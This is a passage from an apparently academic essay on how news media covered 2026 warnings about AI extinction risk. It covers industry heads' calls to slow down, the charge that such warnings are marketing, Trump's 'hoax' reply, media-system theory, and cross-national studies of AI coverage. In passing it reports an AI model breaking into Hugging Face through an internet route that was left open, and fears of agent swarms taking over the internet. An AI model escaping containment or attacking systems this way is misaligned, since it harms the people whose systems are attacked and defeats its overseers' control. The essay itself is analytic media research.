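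This calculation concerns what the speaker believes, and a sincere person can be wrong. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith but argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it. He complains that journalists did not ask how Hubinger reached his figure. People who build models are qualified to describe how their employer behaves, but that work does not obviously qualify them to forecast the fate of humanity.

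### Company heads and the marketing charge

A warning from a company head can also go against the speaker's interest. In January 2026, Dario Amodei listed AI companies among the risks of AI and admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to write, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators this access.

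*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals endorsed the essay the same day: Elon Musk about an hour after it appeared, Sam Altman 90 minutes after Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that these people rarely agree, so their agreement was itself news. But the industry was still divided. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to ensure its own safety, and that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new rules. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

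Critics suspect that these warnings are a form of marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous sums need their technology to seem the most powerful in history, and that saying it could end history makes it sound as powerful as possible. Customers may then infer that it can also handle routine tasks such as email. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and spreads it. It adds that the danger helps developers justify their business, since they can say that someone less careful will build the technology if they don't.

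Another version of the charge concerns regulation. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting AI companies decide how governments treat them. Strict rules might also protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

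*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the strongest reply to the claim that fear of AI is mainly a sales technique. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. LeCun runs an AI company and is not worried, while Hinton and Bengio left other work to warn the public. If the claim were true, one might expect LeCun to be the one giving warnings.

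Alexander gives good evidence against the claim that the leaders made up their fears. That evidence is weaker against Serazio's view that the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends them to. Jacobin's writer also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. The dispute is about whether the companies would accept rules that hurt them.

The companies' sacrifices are therefore better evidence than their writing. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. But a company can abandon voluntary steps if they become too expensive. A company would provide more convincing evidence by backing a specific law that would end its lead.

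Such statements may become less newsworthy as they become routine. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) could report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

### Scientists, politicians and religious leaders

Independent scientists are not always critical, even though they have no product to sell. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that cited researchers outside companies were more often positive than negative, partly because many of those researchers were describing their own inventions. The climate studies also suggest that scientists will struggle to raise public concern by supplying information alone. Their main influence may come through politicians. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts, and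 cited Hinton's Nobel Prize. Ball thinks such deference goes too far, since Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists.

In indexing theory, politicians matter most because their arguments make up the official debate. They can also hold hearings and propose laws, which give reporters something new to cover. In September, 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, according to Berkowitz. Knowing a politician's party makes the message easier to interpret but may put off voters from the other party.

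Religious leaders are harder to classify, and Vicsek and colleagues had no category for them. Pope Francis spoke about AI at the G7 summit in 2024, and his successor, Leo XIV, said he chose his name partly because of the challenge AI poses to human dignity and work. A pope has no shares in AI companies and has followers in every party, so his cue should influence an unusually broad audience. But he has no special knowledge of whether machines will escape human control. Indexing predicts that American reporters will mostly quote him when he appears beside governments, as Francis did. Polling Catholics and non-Catholics before and after a papal statement could show whether it affects their concern about AI.

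### A slowdown and a "hoax"

President Trump answered the companies on Monday 14 September in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and efforts to restrain the technology a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (*I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026) reports that he also telephoned Huang during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over."

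Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His supporters already had opinions about those subjects, so they could work out where to stand on AI without studying it. An elite cue can work this way even when it contains no information about the subject.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant to make the warnings look foolish, but the question makes them more credible, because companies that ask for rules that would ruin them are acting against their own interest. Critics who suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, have to assume that the rules would help the companies. David Sacks, Trump's ally on AI, shared this suspicion and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.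 The same rules cannot both ruin the companies and help them, though they might ruin small companies and help large ones.

### Did the denial keep the story alive?

Trump's denial probably extended the coverage, at least briefly. ABC's evening newscast led with it on 15 September, a day after NBC had led with the companies' call for a slowdown. On 21 September he dismissed the warnings again, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports. On 29 September he held a press briefing with AI executives after a White House meeting.

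Indexing suggests that a denial lengthens a story while other powerful people keep contradicting it, and shortens it once they stop. In mid-September, Trump's denial drew plenty of contradiction from company heads, Congress and abroad. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted his remark with calls for guardrails in both Europe and China. If Republicans in Congress and the company heads had fallen silent, reporters would have had nobody of similar standing to dispute the president's statement. Trump might have shortened the story more effectively by ignoring the warnings altogether.

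One case cannot settle this, because Amodei's essay would have drawn some coverage anyway. Researchers could compare hourly airtime before and after the posts, then do the same for other warnings that a president answered or ignored. They should measure belief separately, because a denial can keep a forecast in the news while persuading the president's supporters that it is false.

### Did outlets divide by party?

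The outlets only partly divided along party lines. On the right, Fox News attacked the networks for spreading panic. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in the magazine *The New American*, Dragu (2026) asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. On the left, Salon's headline *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) set the president against both parties. But *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, was as scornful of the warnings as Fox News. Left-wing critics thought companies were using the warnings to seek investment and favourable laws, while right-wing critics saw a plot against the president or a grab for power.

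These are mostly opinion pieces, so they show the arguments each side could make, not how much coverage each outlet gave the story. If Trump's remark divided the news, the gap between the airtime Fox News and its rivals gave the story should have widened after 14 September. A gap that existed before then would point to older differences between their audiences.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

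Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children, copyright infringement and election deepfakes as dangers that need laws now. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who argues that warnings about threats to human existence can obscure such harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Talk of rogue machines can also shift blame from developers to the AI. Reports of the Hugging Face break-in often said the AI had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

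But the extinction story brought that security failure to a far larger audience. The headline experiments found that readers did not become less concerned about present harms, but it is still unclear whether newspapers drop other stories to make room for coverage of extinction.

To find out whether extinction stories displace stories about present harms, researchers would have to measure both the number of stories about present harms and their share of AI coverage. In an invented example, newspapers publish 100 AI stories in an ordinary week, 40 of them about present harms. During a media storm they publish 300, 50 of them about present harms. The number has risen by ten even though the share has fallen from 40% to 17%. Only a fall in the number, larger than the usual variation from week to week, would show that extinction stories had displaced the others.

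Vicsek and colleagues have published their coding scheme, so others could apply it to the same three newspapers in September 2026. In their sample, 25% of articles mentioned bias or inequality and 20% mentioned surveillance or privacy. A recount should also record whether each article about the break-in names OpenAI or only "the AI" as responsible, since a newspaper could cover present harms just as often without saying who caused them.

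## How do national media systems shape attention?

Most research on media storms and indexing concerns the United States, where private companies own most news outlets and compete for audiences. Other countries have different media systems, meaning lasting patterns of ownership, state involvement, party ties and journalistic norms, so the same forecast could lead the news in one country and barely appear in another, even if it alarms people equally in both.

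### Four dimensions and three models

The standard classification of media systems comes from two political communication scholars, Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini. In the early 1980s they compared American and Italian television news and noticed that American journalists, despite their reputation for objectivity, interpreted events much more than Italian journalists did. Their book *Comparing Media Systems* (2004) extended the comparison to 18 democracies in Western Europe and North America.

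Hallin and Mancini compare countries' media systems on four dimensions. The first is the media market, especially whether newspapers ever reached a mass readership. The second is political parallelism, or how closely news outlets mirror the country's political divisions. The third is journalistic professionalism, which is high when journalists follow shared standards of their own and low when they mainly serve owners or parties. The fourth is the role of the state, which may own, subsidise, regulate or censor the media.

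Certain features of media systems occur together, which gives three models. The United States is the clearest example of the Liberal model, in which commercial outlets dominate, most try to look neutral, and the state does little. Sweden belongs to the Democratic Corporatist model. It has a large newspaper readership, a history of party newspapers alongside commercial ones, and strong professional standards. The state subsidises the press and supports public broadcasting while preserving press freedom. Italy belongs to the Polarized Pluralist model. Its newspapers have a small, politically engaged readership, so television matters more, and governments, parties and businessmen with political ties often use the media for their own ends.

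Many countries fit these models only partly. Britain has strong public broadcasting and highly partisan newspapers, so Hallin and Mancini put it between the Liberal and Democratic Corporatist models. They also warn that media systems change. For example, they classed political parallelism in the United States as low, which no longer describes American cable news.

The main objection is that the models describe Western democracies. Hallin and Mancini acknowledged this and asked others not to apply the models elsewhere unmodified. They later invited specialists on countries including Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa to explain, in *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World*, where the four dimensions fitted and where they did not. Researchers are still revising the framework, and Labio‐Bernal, Rubira‐García and Poceviciene (2024) edited a collection on it for its twentieth anniversary.

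The dimensions apply to more countries than the models do. Every country has some kind of media market and some state policy towards the press, but China's media system differs from Italy's in kind, not just in degree. In a state-directed system, the ruling party owns the leading outlets and can instruct the others. In a hybrid system, commercial outlets and contested elections coexist with heavy official pressure, so an owner might drop a story for fear of losing a licence or government advertising.

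Another weakness is the word "system". Hallin later wrote that he and Mancini had treated the term as common sense and said little about what it meant. If a country's newspapers, broadcasters and online outlets behave very differently, its "system" may be little more than an average of them.

### What the theory predicts

Commercial competition should produce sharper surges in coverage, because outlets that depend on advertising have the most to lose by ignoring a story their rivals are leading with. These surges should also end sooner where no outlet has a duty to keep covering the subject. Reporters may find it harder to persuade editors to run another story once they run out of new angles, according to research reviewed in *A topic among others*, a study of Finnish journalists.

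Strong public broadcasting should make coverage steadier, because a broadcaster with secure funding loses less by ignoring its rivals and can return to a subject later. This effect depends on the broadcaster's political independence. British public broadcasting has considerable protection from political control, whereas in southern Europe governments or parliamentary parties have often had a large say in how public broadcasters are run. A broadcaster under that kind of influence may follow the parties' priorities instead.

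Party-aligned outlets will probably split, with some treating a forecast as an emergency and others as a hoax or a sales pitch. Where the state directs the media, coverage will probably follow official priorities, which could mean silence or, if the government wants to discuss AI safety, a place on every front page.

| Feature of the media system | Expected coverage of a forecast | What would count against it |
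|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | A sharp surge and a quick fall | Public broadcasters surge just as sharply |
| Strong, independent public broadcasting | A lower peak and more follow-up reports | Coverage stops as soon as commercial rivals lose interest |
| Party-aligned outlets | Rival outlets differ in space or tone | Rival outlets give it similar space and the same verdict |
| State direction | Attention rises and falls with official statements | A surge that officials neither started nor encouraged |

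Testing the first two predictions requires a measure of how sharply coverage peaks. One simple measure is the share of a month's stories that appear on the three busiest days, which would be 10% if coverage were even. In an invented example, 300 stories about a forecast appear in each of two countries over 30 days. The three busiest days account for 150 stories (50%) in the first country and 45 (15%) in the second. A count of articles would not show this difference.

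In Britain, newspapers should be divided and BBC coverage steadier. Britain is a useful test because both kinds of outlet report the same events to the same public.

### Influences outside the media system

Language affects how quickly a forecast spreads. Editors in Dublin or Delhi could read Jacob Coxon's English posts directly, while editors in Seoul or São Paulo were more likely to rely on a translation. An English-speaking country may therefore seem more interested in AI warnings only because it has easier access to them.

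Wire services such as the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse sell the same reports to outlets around the world, which makes coverage look more alike than it would if every newsroom did its own reporting. Suppose newspapers in country A print 100 articles about a warning, 90 of them agency copy, and newspapers in country B print 60, 20 of them agency copy. Country A has more coverage, but its journalists wrote only 10 of the articles, while country B's wrote 40. A fair comparison would count agency copy and the newspapers' own articles separately.

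A domestic AI industry gives reporters local executives to question and local jobs to worry about. Specialist reporters matter for follow-up, because a newspaper without them may print the agency story without reporting further. Rich countries usually have more of both, and a comparison of two or three countries cannot separate their effects from those of the media system.

### COVID-19 in the United States and China

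*Media Systems and Attention Cycles* (Wirz, Shao and colleagues, 2022) compared newspaper coverage of COVID-19 in the United States and China from January to May 2020. American coverage peaked later and then stayed high, while Chinese coverage fluctuated more. The most prominent topics in Chinese newspapers concerned China's response to the outbreak, while American newspapers concentrated on politics. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Conflict vs. community* adds that much of the American coverage was about conflict between levels of government.

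The more commercial system, the United States, had steadier coverage than China, which appears to contradict the prediction about commercial competition. But the virus reached the two countries at different times. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January and had largely contained its first wave by 13 March, when the United States declared a national emergency and American deaths were about to climb steeply. Differences in the epidemic alone could have produced an early, uneven curve of coverage in China and a late, high one in the United States.

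*Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of four countries, found that the volume of news in each country closely followed the number of new cases. Public interest, measured by Reddit comments and Wikipedia page views, peaked before news coverage did and then fell sharply, although cases and coverage both remained high. Differences between media systems may therefore explain what newspapers wrote about COVID-19 better than how much they wrote.

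Evidence about the content of Chinese coverage is stronger. *Framing as an Information Control Strategy in Times of Crisis* (Xia, Huang and Zhang, 2022) analysed more than 4,600 reports published from January to April 2020 by three state-run and four commercial Chinese outlets. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, the outlets published many stories about the sacrifices of doctors and nurses. Once China seemed to have the virus under control, they began contrasting its success with American failure. Commercial outlets did both, but in a more moderate tone. The authorities also censored dozens of commercial reports early on, which Xia and colleagues see as a way to show those outlets the limits.

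Readers' attention seems to have moved too. After mid-March, searches for the "U.S. epidemic" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose above the February peak for the "Wuhan epidemic". This fits the prediction that coverage under state direction follows official priorities, and it suggests that a state can direct coverage without owning the outlet. But the American outbreak was major news worldwide by then, so Chinese readers might have searched for it anyway.

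*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, is a platform for political signals and not really a space for news, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media. If it covered AI risk more, that would be good evidence that officials cared about the subject, but not that anyone else did. Foreign forecasts also face an obstacle there because the newspaper has cut its foreign coverage under Xi Jinping, according to the University of Kansas' *Official newspaper of China has reduced foreign news coverage*.

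### Climate change in 27 countries

In *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013) collected 152,125 articles published between 1996 and 2010 in 37 leading newspapers from 27 countries, and measured the share of each newspaper's articles that mentioned climate change.

Coverage of climate change grew in every country, and its overall share of articles rose from around 0.2% in the late 1990s to 1.26% in 2006–2009. Over the whole period, Australia had the highest share (1.42%) and India one of the lowest (0.28%). Attention peaked during the annual United Nations climate conferences, particularly Copenhagen in 2009.

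Schmidt and colleagues then looked for what set the high-coverage countries apart. In the sample as a whole, the countries most vulnerable to climate change covered it no more than others did. Among countries without emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which were mostly poorer, the more vulnerable ones gave it about 1.5 times as much coverage. Among countries with targets, the more vulnerable ones covered it less.

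Obligations predicted attention better. Between 2001 and 2009, countries with Kyoto targets devoted 0.91% of their articles to climate change, compared with 0.62% elsewhere. Within the first group, coverage was higher where the economy depended more on fossil fuels. For ten of these countries, excluding Russia, whose generous target required no effort, the best-fitting line is

share of articles (%) = 0.83 + 0.091 × net fuel exports (% of GDP)

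Australia's net fuel exports were worth 2.45% of its GDP, for which the line predicts a share of 1.05%. Its actual share was 1.42%. Germany was a net importer, at −2.35%, for which the line predicts 0.62%, and its actual share was 0.41%. The line accounts for 48% of the variation among the ten countries, which is fairly weak for so few cases, and only about 33% without Australia.

The proposed explanation is conflict over emissions limits, which threaten jobs and profits in a country that sells coal. Companies, unions, environmental groups and parties fight over the limits, and reporters cover these fights. In Germany, by contrast, governments accepted the targets early, and much of the reduction came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification. The European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage* concludes that politics drove climate coverage more than weather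 or climate science did.

Schmidt and colleagues deliberately left out media-system variables. But eight of their countries also appear in Hallin and Mancini's classification, so the study's figures allow a rough comparison across media systems.

| Model | Countries in the climate data | Average share of articles, 1997–2009 | Average growth, 1997–2000 to 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Britain, Canada, Ireland, United States | 0.86% | 5.3-fold |
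| Democratic Corporatist | Germany, Netherlands | 0.45% | 5.1-fold |
| Polarized Pluralist | France, Spain | 0.50% | 5.9-fold |

The Liberal countries gave climate change nearly twice as much space, but coverage grew about as fast in all three groups. The difference in volume is hard to interpret because the Liberal countries are also the English-speaking ones, and Canada and the United States had the most carbon-intensive economies of the eight. An earlier study by Shehata and Hopmann, summarised by Schmidt and colleagues, similarly found that two American newspapers covered climate change more than two Swedish ones from 1998 to 2007, but that coverage rose and fell in much the same way in both countries.

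That counts against the prediction about sharper surges but doesn't refute it, because all four were quality newspapers and competition should affect commercial television most. The prediction about party-aligned outlets also needs narrowing. Schmidt and colleagues found that newspapers with different politics in the same country gave climate change very similar amounts of space, even if they wrote different things about it. Researchers should probably look for party division in the verdicts on an AI forecast, not in the number of stories.

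The sample has gaps. Indonesia's high share (1.02%) comes entirely from the *Jakarta Post*, an English-language newspaper whose readers are not typical Indonesians. The Chinese data come only from *People's Daily* and end before the Copenhagen conference. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that vulnerable countries had less coverage than expected because their newsrooms lacked the money, time and knowledge to report on the subject, but the study had no data on the number of specialist reporters.

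Hase, Mahl and colleagues (2021), in *Climate change in news media across the globe*, extended the comparison to 2018 using 71,674 articles from ten countries. Attention again rose with political and scientific events, and partly with societal events. UN conferences influenced attention worldwide, but attention was no longer increasing overall. However, climate coverage in 2021 was 55% higher than in 2020 and reached record levels in six countries, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory (2021).

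Richer countries covered climate change much more often, but newspapers in poorer ones wrote more about its effects on people. Climate Matters' *Comparing Coverage of Climate Change Across the Global North and South* gives the examples of rising seas threatening homes and diseases spreading in India and Thailand. Newspapers that publish fewer articles about a risk can therefore still tell readers more about what it means for them.

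### Which findings apply to a risk with no visible damage?

Of the patterns seen in climate coverage, the effect of scheduled events should apply best to AI. A climate conference brings reporters and heads of government together on a known date, even if there has been no flood that month. An AI summit or a vote on an AI law can do the same. Coverage should rise most in the host country. During the 2007 conference in Bali, Indonesian climate coverage was 3.2 times its level in the surrounding months, compared with an average of 1.4 times in other countries. This is an example of domestication, or reporting a foreign story through a local person, event, interest or law.

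The finding about obligations probably applies to AI too, in which case attention to extraordinary forecasts should be highest where binding rules would cost local companies a lot, rather than where people have most to lose from the technology. The comparison is imperfect because fossil fuel companies mostly fought limits, whereas several heads of AI companies have asked for them. Conflict over AI might therefore have to come from another source, such as a president who rejects the warnings.

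Vulnerability to climate change did little to attract news coverage of it, even though droughts and storms were already doing damage. The lack of AI victims may therefore be less of a handicap than it seems, provided there is a political fight to report. Swine flu is a more direct example of attention before damage. Pew Research Center's *China* (2009) found that *People's Daily* covered the disease heavily and with obvious alarm during two weeks in 2009 when China identified a single case. But people were already dying of swine flu abroad and doctors could count the cases, which is impossible for a superintelligence that does not exist.

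The long plateau in American COVID-19 coverage is a poor guide to how long coverage of an AI forecast will last. New COVID-19 figures arrived every day, and each gave reporters a reason for another story. A forecast produces no daily figures, so without incidents or political disputes its coverage should fall much sooner. The early drop in public interest is more worrying for campaigners, since it came while COVID-19 was still killing people in their communities.

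Chinese media often contrast events at home with those abroad, and they can do so even when there has been no damage at home. State and commercial outlets could prominently report American warnings about AI as evidence that American companies are reckless while saying very little about the risks of Chinese systems. A researcher who only counted articles would conclude that China was taking the forecast seriously.

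## What do studies of AI coverage in different countries show?

Researchers have compared countries' AI coverage much less thoroughly than their climate coverage. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published since 2020 and found only ten that compared countries or regions. Twenty-three of the 55 dealt only with English-speaking media, and 31 included the United States or Britain. Most of the comparisons use content analysis, in which researchers sort articles by topic, tone or argument and count the results.

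### Existential risk in 27 countries

Allaham and colleagues covered the most countries, drawing on the 42,853 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that they could read. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the articles that described an effect of AI and summarize each negative impact in one sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, agreed almost perfectly, and arrived at 12 broad categories of risk. GPT-4o then sorted the rest. The researchers analysed only the six categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the summaries they had put there by hand.

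Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and deception, 32.9% legal and rights-related risks such as loss of privacy, 14.2% cognitive risks such as relying too much on AI, and 8.3% unsafe content. Existential risks, which included human extinction and loss of control over AI, came fifth at 7.2%, ahead of environmental risks at 1.9%. The shares total more than 100% because an article could mention several risks.

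Existential risk came fifth only because the researchers left out six of the 12 categories. Across all 12, it ranks ninth, with 1,647 of the summaries (3.5%), behind subjects such as system failures, problems with regulation and false information produced by AI. The 7.2% is also a share of only the articles that mention some harm. It represents about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles the researchers could read.

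The regional results are harder to interpret, because a single country supplies much of each region's sample.

| Region | Largest source of articles | Articles mentioning societal risks | Articles mentioning existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria (55%) | 55.6% | Lowest of the six regions |
| Asia | India (48%) | 48.6% | Below 9.0% |
| Europe | Britain (68%) | 52.2% | 9.0% |
| Middle East | Israel (92%) | 43.0% | 9.0% |
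| North America | United States (91%) | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Oceania | Australia (65%) | 50.2% | Below 9.0% |

Outlets in Europe and the Middle East gave existential risk more space than those in other regions, but British and Irish outlets published 87% of the European articles, while Germany, France and Italy together supplied 7%. The Middle Eastern sample covers only Israel and Turkey. Allaham and colleagues write that existential risk ranked fourth in Europe, but by their percentages it ranked fifth there too, behind unsafe content.

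An outlet's politics mattered about as much as its region. Worldwide, 9.1% of articles in right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-wing ones. This 2.3-point gap is the same size as the one between Europe and North America. In Oceania, the share in right-wing outlets reached 23.1%, though the sample contained very few right-wing outlets there.

GPT-4o also found too many existential risks. Of the 38 hand-sorted summaries that the researchers called existential, it found about 36, but it gave the same label to about 12 others. So about 75% of its existential labels were right, and it caught about 95% of the real cases. Correcting the total for both kinds of error gives

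1,647 × 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 1,300

or 2.7% of all the summaries. The published instructions to the model may explain some of the errors, because they define "existential threats" in almost the same words as ethical problems such as unequal access to AI, apparently by mistake. Allaham and colleagues did not report the model's accuracy by region. If a quarter of its existential labels were wrong in Europe and none were wrong in North America, the gap between the two would disappear. Such an uneven split is unlikely, but a milder one could still account for part of the gap.

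### AI safety in six countries

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team compared AI coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same months. They could read 31,252 articles, 17.5% of those they had selected, and GPT-4o found 36,793 negative impacts in 12,385 of them. This time they used categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven groups. With these categories, GPT-4o's average accuracy score on 300 hand-sorted summaries (F1, which combines the two kinds of error above) was 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

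| Country | Articles | Outlet with most articles | Malicious use | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | AI safety and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | *Forbes* (10%) | 31.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Britain | 2,114 | *The Guardian* (38%) | 38.0% | 36.8% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | *The Times of India* (47%) | 34.6% | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | *The Sydney Morning Herald* (40%) | 38.7% | 34.6% | 14.4% |
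| Israel | 266 | *The Jerusalem Post* (71%) | 35.0% | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | *Daily Maverick* (72%) | 32.5% | 44.7% | 18.4% |

For each category, Allaham and colleagues ran a chi-square test, which asks whether the shares differ by more than chance would usually produce if all six countries were really alike. The differences passed this test in every category except privacy and security. The test does not identify which countries differ from which, but a margin of error for each share can help. For a share p of n articles, the 95% margin is roughly

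1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For AI safety, the range is 19.2% to 21.0% for the United States, 12.9% to 16.8% for India, and 11.5% to 17.3% for Australia. Outlets in India and Australia therefore probably wrote less about AI safety than American ones. Israel's range runs from 16.5% to 26.4%, so its first place is uncertain. These ranges are too narrow, because articles from one newspaper share editors and reporters, and in both Israel and South Africa a single newspaper supplied more than 70% of the articles.

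The category "AI safety and failures" is also much broader than existential risk. It includes AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous capabilities, chatbots that give unreliable answers, systems nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI. In this category, left-wing outlets in the American sample wrote about unreliable systems, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI escaping control or wiping out humanity. Two newspapers could therefore give the category the same share of their coverage while warning about different risks.

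The two studies rank the United States and Britain differently, perhaps because they measured different categories. One found that existential risk came up more often in a mostly British sample from Europe than in a North American one. The other found that American outlets mentioned AI safety slightly more often than British ones. These results don't contradict each other, but neither shows which country's press gave extinction more attention.

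### Caution in the North, optimism in the South

Several studies have measured the tone of AI coverage instead of the risks it mentions. The broadest is by Ittefaq and colleagues, who used software to sort articles published from 2010 to 2023 in 12 newspapers from 12 countries. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they found nine main ways of presenting AI in 38,787 articles, and business and the economy was the most common. Sanguinetti reports that newspapers in richer northern countries were more negative, especially about regulation, ethics and jobs, while those in the global South more often presented AI as a solution to problems in areas such as health.

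Ittefaq and colleagues attribute this to different journalistic cultures, with Western newspapers more concerned about individuals and their data, and Southeast Asian newspapers about collective development. This explanation is plausible, but the study covers roughly one newspaper per country, so we can't tell whether a result reflects the country or the newspaper.

Other comparisons mostly found the same pattern. Wang, Downey and Yang found that newspapers in India and China were more confident about AI than British ones, which raised concerns about its effects on individuals and the public. Nguyen and Hekman found that the *Washington Post* was more critical of AI and more supportive of regulation than the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong that concentrated on economic growth. Bárbara Mota's study, as described by Freie Universität Berlin (2026), also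 found a divide between the North and the South, based on 6,829 articles from 2010 to 2024 in six newspapers from each.

The most recent figures come from Carma, a commercial media-monitoring company, which analysed 12,000 articles published in 2025 across 37 countries and territories. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, 57% of the coverage was positive. European outlets were cautious, while those in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development.

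In an earlier study, *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Duberry and Hamidi (2021) examined 35 articles and judged the American ones more optimistic than pessimistic and the European ones more balanced. But the only American newspaper they included was the *New York Times*, and all the articles were about AI and the pandemic, when many people hoped AI would help fight the virus.

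Most of these studies cannot show whether newspapers cover AI more negatively than they cover other topics. Piper and Pearman (2026) addressed this problem in *The Many Morals of AI* with 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used language models to extract the lesson, or "moral", that each article implied. North American articles more often implied a need for caution and focused less on innovation and collaboration than articles from the other regions. But North American news is also more negative in general, which explained most of the difference.

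Suppose 60% of all North American news stories are negative, compared with 35% of Indian ones. Suppose also that 50% of North American stories about AI urge caution, compared with 25% of Indian ones. Both gaps are 25 points. A researcher who looked only at the AI stories would conclude that North American journalists were unusually afraid of AI, when they had only treated it like any other subject.

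### AI as a national project

Studies of single countries often find journalists writing about AI as part of the nation's economic future. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that Carolijn van Noort found constant pride and optimism and almost no mention of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. This fits the prediction that coverage under state direction follows official priorities. However, van Noort studied CGTN, China's international broadcaster, and Chinese audiences may get different coverage. Still, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer also found an emphasis on economic potential, in line with government industrial policy, in *People's Daily Online* and on the social media platform WeChat.

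Taiwan's news outlets are similarly hopeful about AI, although no ruling party instructs them. For a master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles that four Taiwanese outlets published after ChatGPT's release. The articles combined optimism about the technology with national pride, and often linked generative AI to Taiwan's competitiveness and its position in making computer chips. Since mainland China and Taiwan have very different media systems, this similarity suggests that a domestic industry and national rivalry can encourage optimistic coverage under either system.

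German politicians and journalists have also linked AI to national development, according to a study of news articles and parliamentary documents that Köstler and Ossewaarde published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But the same texts included concerns about inclusion, accountability and oversight. German journalists may therefore have been more willing than Chinese journalists to discuss problems, but no study has measured coverage in both countries with the same method.

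Business can dominate coverage even in countries with no leading AI company. In *From industry hype to emerging criticism*, Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 7,000 articles that four Chilean newspapers published from 2008 to 2023 and found industry topics especially prominent. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* examined 3,560 articles from 13 online outlets between July 2023 and February 2024. The articles concentrated on product launches and uses at work, and coverage came in bursts prompted by particular events. Researchers have found much the same in richer countries, so these two studies can't show that Chile or Brazil is different.

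### Similar stories in different countries

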